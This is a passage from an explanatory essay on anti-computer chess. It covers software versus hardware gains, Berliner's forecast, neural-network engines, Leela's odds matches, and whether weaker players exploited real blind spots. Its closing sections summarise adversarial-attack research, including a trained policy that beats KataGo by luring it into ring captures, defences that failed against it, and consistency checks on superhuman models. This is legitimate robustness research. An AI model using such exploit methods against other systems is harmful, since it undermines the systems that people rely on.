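| Stockfish 3 (2013) to Stockfish 13 (2021) | 189 | 190 |

For Crafty, hardware accounts for between half and just over two-thirds of the gain. This agrees with a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, summarised in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Grace found that software gains in chess and several other areas were 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains. For chess, she attributed to software any improvement that faster hardware did not explain, so an error in the estimated gain from doubling hardware speed would affect both shares.

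The Rebel comparison favours software more strongly but covers a different period. Stockfish 13 used a small neural network for evaluation, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) records a clear jump in Stockfish's strength when its developers introduced this method in 2020. Some of the 941 points therefore came long after anti-computer play had stopped winning. Hippke also argues that no single percentage can be right, because each doubling of speed brings a smaller gain than the last. Software's share grows as the period gets longer.

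Two other tests used engines without neural networks. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gave Stockfish 8 only as much computing power as a 1997 PC and still estimated its rating at about 3000. With better software, IBM would not have needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. In 2014 Silver matched Komodo 8 on a smartphone against a top 2006 engine on a desktop computer 50 times faster, and Regan reports that Komodo won easily. The desktop's speed advantage was 5.6 doublings, worth between 200 and 430 rating points, so eight years of software improvements had added more than that.

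None of these tests began from locked positions. They measure how much each improvement contributed to general strength, and the shares could be different for the weakness that anti-computer players exploited. Selective search and evaluation probably did more than hardware to counter slow attacks, because a machine six times as fast searches only one ply deeper, while a suitable evaluation term can detect the danger at the depth already reached.

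### Berliner's forecast

In 1973 Berliner set out what a master-level program would need, and he thought existing programs could not reach that level, mainly because of the horizon effect. In his thesis a year later, he wrote more bluntly that programs whose computation grew exponentially with search depth would "never attain the Master level of play".

The forecast looked reasonable at the time. Berliner noted that programs had made almost no progress against people between 1968 and 1973. He believed that a master had to look at least 14 plies ahead about once a game, while the best programs searched five. Searching two more plies took about 20 times as long, so searching nine more to reach 14 would take about 700,000 times as long (20^4.5).

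Berliner's prediction failed within ten years. Belle earned the US master title in 1983, and Berliner's own machine, HiTech, became the first with a recognised rating above 2400 in 1988. Both relied on searches that grew exponentially with depth. Hardware improved faster than Berliner had allowed for, and master-level programs turned out not to need to search 14 plies in every line. Long calculations mostly consist of forcing moves, which search extensions could follow.

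Berliner was right that a deeper search would only move the horizon. Marsland still called the horizon effect an "unresolved defect" in 1992, in a passage quoted by the Chessprogramming wiki. Late move reductions even brought the horizon closer in lines an engine treated as unimportant. But the effect became harder for a person to exploit. The player had to find a plan too long for the engine to detect in time and carry it out without a tactical mistake, while evaluation functions increasingly accounted for the danger signs.

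Berliner was also right about how narrow the search had to become. He wanted a program to examine about 5,000 positions per move and still reach 14 plies, which requires a branching factor below 1.9. Late move reductions eventually brought engines close to that figure. But Berliner had expected programs to choose their few moves by understanding the position, while the later engines mostly used mechanical rules and still examined millions or billions of positions.

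In 1990 Berliner and three colleagues made a more careful forecast, that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not lead to world championship level in the foreseeable future. That same year Hsu's group predicted that a basic search of 14 or 15 plies would bring Deep Thought's successor to a rating of 3400. Murray Campbell, who later helped build Deep Blue, co-wrote both papers. Regan places Deep Blue between the two forecasts. It beat the world champion with a basic search of about 12 plies, though its rating was well short of 3400. Its builders had also added a great deal of chess knowledge, so its win did not test Berliner's claim about depth alone.

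## What did neural networks change in closed positions?

A programmer improving an evaluation function by hand had to decide which features of a position to count and how much each was worth. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind presented in December 2017, needed neither decision. Its evaluation function was a neural network, a formula with millions of weights that a computer adjusts from examples. The programmers gave it the rules and the positions of the pieces, but no terms for weak pawns, open files or the king's shelter.

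### Scores learned from finished games

AlphaZero started with random weights and learned by playing against itself. After each game, the training program labelled every position with the final result z, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the viewpoint of the side to move. The network had its own prediction v for each position. According to Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, training adjusted the weights to reduce the error

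(z − v)²

In the earlier example of a slow attack, Black needed eight quiet moves before winning a rook. Suppose 100 training games reach similar positions, with five of the eight moves already made, and White wins 15, draws 25 and loses 60. The prediction with the smallest total error is the average result, (15 − 60) / 100 = −0.45. The hand-written formula gave White's active move +0.3 of a pawn, but a network that has learned from these games scores the position as bad for White because White lost most of them.

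Training labels every position in a game with the game's final result, however far the position is from the end. A knight move 60 plies before checkmate is therefore credited with a win that no search could have found at the time. A later blunder can reverse the result, but such accidents largely cancel out over many games. But the network cannot learn about an attack that neither side ever carries out in training.

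This method suits closed positions better than match testing, which could hardly detect an improvement limited to one rare kind of position. Training corrects the network separately on every position. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained their largest network on 500 million games of about 200 positions each, or about 100 billion positions in total. If one per cent of those had a locked centre, the network would have had a billion examples to learn from.

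Monroe and Chalmers build networks for Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which volunteers created because DeepMind did not release AlphaZero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) confirms that Leela also learns its evaluation from final results.

### Which moves to look at

AlphaZero's network also gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search. Instead of alpha-beta, the engine uses Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly follows one line to a new position, scores that position with the network and updates the average score of each move along the way. At every step it follows the move with the highest value of

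Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average score so far, P its probability, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the number of visits to the position, and c a constant.

If c = 1 and N = 100, a quiet rook move with Q = 0.10, P = 0.4 and n = 39 scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, while a capture with Q = 0.12, P = 0.05 and n = 9 scores 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17. The engine searches the rook move further, although the capture has the higher average. Late move reductions tended to cut short the search of quiet moves in a slow attack, but a network can give them a high probability if they have worked in training.

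The network makes AlphaZero slow. Klein gives its speed as 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish 8, the hand-written engine it faced. AlphaZero still depended on search. Zahavy and colleagues report that it plays about 1,000 rating points worse if it skips the search and picks the move with the highest probability.

### A small network inside Stockfish

In 2020, Stockfish 12 kept alpha-beta search but replaced its evaluation formula with a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each input combines the square of a king with the type and square of another piece. When any piece except a king moves, only a few inputs change, so the engine can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. The network still took about twice as long as the old formula, but Klein puts the overall gain at about 80 rating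 points.

According to *Chess AI* (2021), this first network learned to predict the score that the hand-written evaluation would give after a search of moderate depth, rather than learning from finished games. It therefore worked like extra search depth. If it had reproduced a 10-ply search perfectly, an 11-ply search using it would have found the loss of the rook from the first move of the eight-move attack. For longer plans, it could do little better than the old formula.

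Later versions of Stockfish took more from Leela. The Stockfish team removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in version 16.1 (2024). For version 18 (2026), they trained the network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, so Stockfish now learns indirectly from finished games. They also said that changes to the search made this version significantly better at evaluating fortresses.

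The newest version, Stockfish 19 (2026), gained up to 44 rating points over version 18. Its network has new inputs for pairs of pawns, which might help it detect locked pawns, but the release announcement contains no claim about blocked positions.

### Evidence from individual positions

Nobody appears to have published a test comparing engines from before and after the adoption of neural networks on the same blocked positions. Monroe and Chalmers give three examples in which a large network handled a long-term feature of the position well. They chose the examples to illustrate their network's strengths, so these show that it can handle such features but not how often it does.

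In one game against Stockfish, Leela, playing Black, pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped a white rook on b3. Stockfish was searching hundreds of millions of positions, but its score turned against White only several moves later. Kasparov had trapped one of Deep Blue's rooks in a similar way in 1996.

Monroe and Chalmers also tested the position without White's pawn on b2, which helped to shut the rook in. With draws counted as half a point, their largest network gave Black an expected score of 67 per cent with the pawn and 56 per cent without it. Removing the pawn improved Black's material balance by a pawn, but the network rated Black lower because the rook could now escape.

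In another example, the network found each move of Nigel Short's king march against Jan Timman, from h2 through g3 and f4 to g5. The network had trained only on games between engines, so it could not have memorised Short's game. Berliner also used a king march as his example of a plan beyond the programs of 1974.

Monroe and Chalmers's third example is a fortress that Stockfish scored as winning for the attacker. These examples do not mean that Leela is the stronger engine overall, since Stockfish still wins most engine championships. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes Leela's evaluation as slow but very strong, and Stockfish's as faster and less precise.

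### Starting without a piece

Games and matches against people on equal terms no longer test an engine this strong, so Leela's developers have it start without a knight, a rook or the queen, a handicap known as "odds". The table gives some results from 2024 to 2026. Blitz means a few minutes per player for the whole game.

| Opponent | Leela starts without | Speed | Leela–human score |
|---|---|---|---|
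| David Navara | Knight | Blitz and other fast games | 3–7 |
| Awonder Liang | Knight | Blitz and other fast games | 9½–4½ |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | One hour, plus 30 seconds a move | 3½–4½ |
| Fabiano Caruana | Knight | Blitz | 8½–½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 9½–4½ |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
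| Jeffery Xiong | Queen, with Xiong missing a knight | Blitz | 14–20 |

Navara played in March 2024, and Liang, who had almost the same rating, played in December. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) credits the improvement to a network trained specifically for games with a missing piece. Just before the Liang match, such a network won 14 games, drew two and lost two against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

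The ordinary networks had shown a new kind of weakness. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that they played worse as more pieces were missing, especially bishops. They neglected the resulting pawn weaknesses as though the bishops were still there. With Shannon's formula, a missing bishop would have lowered the score immediately. A learned evaluation is less reliable in positions unlike those in its training games, and in ordinary games one side is rarely missing a bishop while all the pawns are still on the board.

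The developers also used a setting called contempt, which makes Leela assume its opponent is weaker. Under ordinary minimax, an engine a knight down would have little reason to prefer a losing position that is difficult for its opponent to one that is easy. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in these games, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. This is anti-computer play in reverse, because the engine chooses positions that people handle badly.

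Joel Benjamin, who had helped prepare Deep Blue for Kasparov, beat Leela in a classical match at knight odds in January 2025. He won the first two games, lost one and drew five, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela bots and chooses their settings. Leela examined 20,000 positions a move on the first day, about as many as Pocket Fritz searched in a second, and 30,000 after that. Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost his blitz games against Leela the day after the match ended. Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap of a rook to make more difference than it did.

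### Who wants the position closed?

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half in 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, won the prize. Kaufman explains in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) that Leela often aimed for a closed position, where its opponents could not see how to win without giving back material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average.

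A Lichess player called ArnieChipmunk noticed the same preference in games where Leela starts without a knight. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* recounts that Leela does well after first moves such as 1.d4 and 1.c4, when the position can stay closed, but takes risks in open positions by following sharp, well-known lines. After several attempts to get the right position and win from it, the player won as Black with an 18th-century gambit, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5, and a rook sacrifice that Paul Morphy devised.

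This reverses the old advice to lock the centre against a computer, but the handicap explains much of the reversal. A player with an extra piece usually wants open lines and exchanges, so a strong human who was a knight down would also try to keep the position closed. Leela's ability to wait for 70 moves without ruining its own position is better evidence of a change, because the engines of Levy's time often ruined theirs.

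Leela does not always need a closed position. In the Jerusalem games of November 2025, it won 18, drew eight and lost five. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) attributes the wins to complex tactics that its opponents eventually misjudged. Kaufman also found that 1.e4, which often leads to open play, worked fairly well against Benjamin when Leela played without its kingside knight, but less well when it played without its queenside knight. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) measured how pieces interact in ordinary games and found that top engines keep up more tension, for longer, than leading grandmasters. Their measure does not single out blocked positions, but the finding fits Sadler's explanation better than it fits a simple preference for locked pawns.

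Leela's results when it starts without a rook also depend on the time control. They correspond to a rating of about 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but only 2321 in the slow Jerusalem games, where its opponents averaged 2166. Much of its success in blitz therefore comes from giving people more problems than they can solve in a few seconds. The five human wins in Jerusalem came from exchanging pieces to reach winning endings, so the exchanges that had helped Kramnik in Bahrain still worked for players who started a rook ahead.

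## Did weaker players really find blind spots in a stronger system?

Zahavy and colleagues write that chess players developed anti-computer tactics to beat "superhuman computers" by exploiting their "blind spots". This describes only some of the wins. A win fits this description only if the engine was stronger, judged by its overall results, since otherwise the better player won. The loss also had to come from a weakness that people could describe, because even a clearly weaker player wins now and then, and the player had to be able to win that way again.

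### Who was stronger?

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) dates computers' definitive superiority over humans at chess to 2005, nearly 30 years after players began waiting for engines to make mistakes. In *Man vs Machine* (2003), the statistician Jeff Sonas wrote that top grandmasters had been about 300 rating points ahead of engines a decade earlier, enough to win a 100-game match by about 85–15. In the five years before the article, engines on the best hardware had drawn seven events in a row against players rated 2700 or more.

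| Win | Was the engine stronger? | Known weakness? | Did the player repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy against Chess 4.7, 1978 | No, by about 280 points | Yes, aimless play in quiet positions | Yes, in the same match |
| Kasparov against Deep Blue, last game of 1996 | No, it lost the match 4–2 | Yes, no plan in a blocked position | Once, in the first game of 1997 |
| Kramnik against Deep Fritz, 2002 | About equal | Yes, endings without queens | Twice, until the Fritz team changed openings |
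| Kasparov against X3D Fritz, 2003 | About equal | Yes, locked pawns | No, the match ended a game later |
| Ponomariov against Fritz, 2005 | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Milov against Rybka, a pawn ahead, 2008 | Not after the handicap | Yes, locked pawns | No |
| Nemeth against Fritz, blitz, 2000–2004 | Yes | Yes, taking sacrificed pieces | Yes |
| Nakamura against Rybka, blitz, 2008 | Yes | Yes, locked pawns | Probably |

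Van der Wiel's 1995 win over HIARCS belongs with the early cases. Sonas (2003), in *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, rates the leading engines at 2444 against people for 1995 to 1997, below grandmaster level. The gap was wider in 1985, when Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. Kasparov (2010) recalls getting into trouble against one of them and tricking it with a sacrifice it should have refused. The trick exploited a known weakness, but the machine was far weaker than he was.

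Ponomariov did face stronger opposition, since the engines outscored the grandmasters in Bilbao by a margin equivalent to 120 rating points. But a player rated 120 points lower can still expect to score a third of the available game points, so one win in that event needs no special explanation.

Milov had a handicap in his favour when he beat Rybka, though his win otherwise looks like a textbook case of a weaker player exploiting a blind spot. *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (Kaufman, 2008) describes how the position closed early and Milov calmly built up an attack, while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late for counterplay. Kaufman, who worked on Rybka, put its strength at 3000 to 3100, about 345 points above Milov, but valued Rybka's missing pawn and Milov's first move at perhaps 500 points together. By those figures Milov was the favourite, with an expected score of about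 71 per cent.

### Bait and a blocked board

Eduard Nemeth, a German amateur, beat commercial engines in five-minute games by offering them material. The database page *Eduard Nemeth* gives his highest rating as 2100 and lists ten wins and a draw from 2000 to 2004. Sonas puts the rating of leading engines against people in 1998 to 2000 at 2647. Against that rating, a 2100 player would be expected to score about 4 per cent, or less than half a point from 11 games.

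However, the score could still be due to luck, because the database may hold only the games somebody thought worth keeping. A player who scored 4 per cent would collect 10½ points in about 255 games, and someone with an engine at home can play that many blitz games in a few weeks.

The moves themselves are better evidence of a blind spot. In a game Tsavdaris posted in *How to beat chess computers by Eduard Nemeth*, Nemeth left a pawn undefended and then gave up a bishop on f7. Fritz 8 could have returned a piece with 7...g6 and stayed a pawn ahead. Instead, it kept the piece by moving its king into the centre. The king went on to capture a rook on a1, and Fritz was checkmated on move 24. The engine consistently valued material too highly and its king's safety too little.

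Nakamura beat Rybka in a three-minute game in 2008 by locking the pawns, giving up two rooks for minor pieces and waiting. Kaufman's rating for Rybka implies that even a 2705 player would score only 12 per cent against it in slow games. In *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Copeland recalls watching masters first draw against the engine by closing the position, then find ways to win by trial and error. This suggests a method rather than an accident, although Copeland is unsure of the memory and doesn't say how many games the masters lost along the way. Rybka was also very short of time against Nakamura, so that game doesn't show that the method would have worked at tournament speed.

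### How players found the weaknesses

Shannon and Berliner had published the main faults of chess engines, so players didn't need to read an engine's code. A rough idea of these faults was enough to choose a type of position, though not a particular move.

*Creating computer-resistant chess variants* (Juhnke, 2014) gives another reason people wanted queens off the board and pawns locked. People understand groups of pieces that stay together for a while, and locked pawns stay where they are. A queen can change the situation on the far side of the board in one move.

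Players refined the general idea over many games, and it helped that engines did not learn from their defeats. The rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association offers some tentative evidence of this learning. The association had set the level of its list from 337 tournament games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991, and it sometimes discarded older games because it believed people had become better at exploiting engines. In August 2000 it cut every rating by 100 points because the best programs were doing worse against people than the list implied. Its chairman named a "human learning effect" as one possible cause. Another was that games between engines exaggerate the differences between them, so the 100 points are a poor measure of how much people learned.

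Having a copy of the program made practice much easier. Nemeth could test the same bait at home as often as he liked, and Kramnik had practised against Fritz before Bahrain. Milov asked for the same access after losing to Rybka on even terms. He thought he could make a match competitive with a copy, similar hardware and about a month of paid preparation.

Because most engines shared a design, an idea that worked on one often worked on others. Tsavdaris reports that Shredder 10, from a different programmer, also failed to find the bishop sacrifice that Nemeth played against Fritz. This is only one position, and failing to find a sacrifice as White doesn't show that an engine would mishandle it as Black. The broader evidence is that players used locked pawns against Chess 4.7, HIARCS, Deep Blue, Fritz and Rybka over a period of 30 years.

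### Why a known weakness did not guarantee a win

Slow plans gave players more moves on which to make a tactical mistake. If a player has a chance p of a losing oversight on each move, the chance of getting through n moves without one is

(1 − p)^n

If the danger on each move, p, is 1 per cent, a player has a 74 per cent chance of surviving 30 moves and a 61 per cent chance of surviving 50. Nakamura's game lasted 271 moves, and his chance of surviving that many would have been only 7 per cent at the same rate, but 76 per cent if p were 0.1 per cent. A completely blocked board therefore improves a player's chances only if it reduces the danger on each move by a larger factor than it lengthens the game.

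Fatigue probably made human players more error-prone as a match went on. Sonas found that engines scored progressively better against people during one-on-one matches, but not during tournaments. He thought fatigue was the likely cause, but said players might also have used up their best opening ideas early.

Kaufman doubted that any human could score more than about 30 per cent against Rybka, even with White in every game and massive preparation. With White, which is worth about 50 rating points, a player of Milov's rating would be expected to score 15 per cent without special preparation. Preparation would have to add about 150 points to raise that to 30 per cent. That would be a large gain from studying one opponent, but Rybka would still be far ahead.

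### How AI researchers use the episode

Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite anti-computer tactics as evidence that very strong programs still have gaps. Their examples include Nakamura's win over Rybka and his later draw with Mittens, a chess bot. They then tested AlphaZero on two small sets of puzzles that people had composed or collected to trick engines. One set contained fortresses and positions like Penrose's. A version with a reduced training set-up solved 4 per cent of that set and 12 per cent of the other, although people can solve most such puzzles.

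When the researchers let AlphaZero start its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the answers, its scores rose to 76 and 96 per cent. So the network could represent the right judgement but had not encountered the positions in training. What it learned did not generalise far. After practising on part of the fortress set, it solved 88 per cent of the rest, but after practising on one Penrose position, it scored only 12 per cent on another.

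The proposed remedy was a team of ten AlphaZero players that were rewarded during training for playing differently from one another. The team solved more puzzles than the original AlphaZero, and choosing the right member for each opening made it about 50 rating points stronger.

Exposing an engine's weakness is easier with a puzzle than in a game, though. A puzzle's composer can put the pieces anywhere, while Levy and Nakamura had to reach a suitable position against an opponent that chose half of the moves. A low puzzle score therefore doesn't show that anyone could beat AlphaZero in a game.

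*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* describes a method of finding errors that requires almost no chess skill. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it. In a test of 400,000 such positions, Leela's score, on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by more than 0.25 in about 200 (0.05 per cent). In another position, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move, but put the chance at zero after the move was played. Eight times as much search reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. These errors are too scattered for a player to build a plan around.

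Programs can now compose difficult positions too. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes some that take Stockfish a long time to solve, probably because so many pieces on the board leave it more moves to search. Needing a longer search is different from making a lasting error of judgement.

The closest parallel to anti-computer chess comes from Go, a game of surrounding territory and capturing groups of stones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet a novice could beat the attacking program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo often predicts that it will win until one move before the capture.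 Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the games and then won 14 out of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Other people repeated the attack on several programs. A clearly stronger system therefore had a specific weakness that weaker players could exploit repeatedly. In chess, people had the idea first and tested it in games, whereas the Go researchers did not know about the weakness until their program found it.

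### How good is the analogy?

The best argument that weaker players found real blind spots is that engines with the same fault rarely exploit it in each other, so thousands of games between them can produce a high rating and leave the fault in place. The Swedish list overrated engines by about 100 points against people, though the exact mix of causes is uncertain. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect a similar problem in Go, where a program that trains only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that fails badly on rings. In both games, exposing the problem took a different kind of opponent.

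Chess engines lost most of their weakness in closed positions as selective search and better evaluation made them stronger overall. Tseng and colleagues tried three defences designed for the Go attack: training on examples of it, nine rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Freshly trained attackers beat all three. One attacker still won 56 per cent of its games against a KataGo network from May 2024 that searched 65,536 positions a move. This suggests that chess engines played closed positions poorly largely because they were weaker players in general, whereas even a very strong Go program can have the Go fault.

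Some anti-computer wins may also have been simply good play. Juhnke's own game, Arimaa, was designed in 2002 to be hard for computers, but within months an engine was playing as well as any human. People regained the lead by discovering better strategy, rather than a bug in the engine, and kept it until 2015.

Wang and colleagues use a stricter standard, a circle of results in which the attacker beats the program, the program beats a third player, and the third player beats the attacker. Without this circle, the attacker may simply be better than the program. Nemeth comes close to meeting the standard, since he beat Fritz, Fritz could beat grandmasters, and a grandmaster would be a heavy favourite against a player rated 2100. Kasparov's win over X3D Fritz does not meet it, because he could beat nearly everyone.
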